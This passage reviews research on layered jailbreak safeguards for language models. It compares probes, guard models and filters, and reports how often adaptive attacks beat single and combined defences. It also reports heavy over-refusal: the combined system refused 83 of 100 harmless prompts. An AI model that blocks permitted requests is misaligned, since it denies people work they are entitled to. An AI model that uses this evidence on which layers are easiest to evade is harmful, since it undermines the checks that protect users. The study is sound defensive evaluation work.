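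Fomin's results show the same problem on unseen data. At the default threshold, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in the Dolly dataset and 17.4% of the emails in the Enron dataset. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the matched comparison with the text filters relied on harmless prompts from the test, which a developer wouldn't have when choosing a threshold for future traffic.

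Text classifiers can also flag many harmless inputs. One version of Fomin's judge flagged 40.6% of ordinary instructions in one dataset and 91.1% of harmless emails in another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, 26% of the harmless benchmark prompts went unanswered with either the guard model or the middle-layer probe, counting the prompts that Vicuna itself refused. Developers therefore need to check a classifier's threshold on traffic like their own, as Anthropic did when it ran its detectors on real conversations.

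The early-layer probe separated two harmless collections of text with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643. It had learned to detect topic or source more than harm, as Fomin's results would suggest.

### Do the layers fail on the same requests?

Cunningham and colleagues checked whether their detectors made different mistakes by comparing how they ranked a fixed set of attacks. With adaptive attackers, this is harder to check because the attacker writes a different prompt for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measure diversity in three ways:

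- They attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful requests get through.
- They send the same prompts to every safeguard and compare which prompts get through.
- They put the safeguards together and attack the whole system.

For the separate attacks, they calculate the correlation φ between the successes against two safeguards. It is 1 if the attacker succeeds on exactly the same requests and 0 if the successes are unrelated. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates against each safeguard, the share of requests on which both attacks succeed is

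p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two safeguards can have a high φ without sharing a weakness, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time on half the requests and 10% on the other half. Two separate runs each succeed on 50% of requests overall, and both succeed on (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41%. If the successes were unrelated, both would succeed on 25%. φ is therefore (0.41 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.64, even with no safeguard.

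Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated a baseline for the correlation due to the difficulty of the requests by repeating the attack on unprotected Vicuna. The average correlation between runs was 0.62. Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair exceeded the baseline by more than 0.026, while the baseline varied by 0.094 between runs. The study therefore found no clear evidence that any pair shared a weakness beyond the difficulty of the requests. It also found no evidence that the safeguards failed independently.

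Tests that sent the same prompts to every safeguard showed that most of the layers added little because they blocked few attacks. Of 800 adaptively attacked prompts, the guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, a check for odd tokens blocked 7, and the early-layer probe and the likelihood filter blocked none. The last two had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts.

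### Which mixtures helped

The third measure is the most relevant to a developer, because real attackers face the whole system. The next table shows how often the first attacker succeeded against several combinations of safeguards. One of the other two safeguards is a system prompt that encourages refusal. The other slightly scrambles several copies of the request and takes a majority vote on the replies. The prediction is the share of requests on which the attacker had beaten every layer separately.

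| Layers | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against the best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Likelihood filter and odd-token check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Odd-token check and scrambled copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All six without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

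None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone, but combining the six weaker layers reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 57%. On Llama 2, however, the six combined did no better than the best of them alone. Adding the six to the guard model made almost no difference.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between predicted and measured success to interactions between the layers. Chance can explain much of it. Suppose two layers do nothing, so that each separate attack succeeds 74% of the time, with the baseline correlation of 0.62. The formula predicts that the attacker will beat both on

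0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

or 67% of requests, which matches the prediction for the two probes. The real success rate against two useless layers would still be 74%, since the attacker needs only one successful run. Either way, separate tests made the combinations look safer than they were.

The study didn't attack a system that combined only a probe and the guard model, the combination closest to the designs at Anthropic and Google. Its results are evidence against adding layers that an attacker can easily evade, but they don't settle whether a strong probe would improve a strong text classifier.

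Layers can also complement each other in how they affect refusals. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, studied models that read both images and text. Some defences, such as a safety reminder in the system prompt, increased refusals of harmful and harmless queries alike. Others, such as rewriting the query, made the model better at telling the two apart. Combining several reminders made the model safer but less helpful, while combining one defence of each kind gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness. The experiments included no probes or text filters.

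In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the seven layers refused a combined 60 of the 100 harmless benchmark prompts when tested separately. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that every layer had let through on its own. It also refused all but two of 400 prompts from OR-Bench. Compared with the guard model alone, the seven layers reduced successful attacks from 9 to 7 out of 300 and raised refusals of harmless benchmark prompts from 26 to 83 out of 100.
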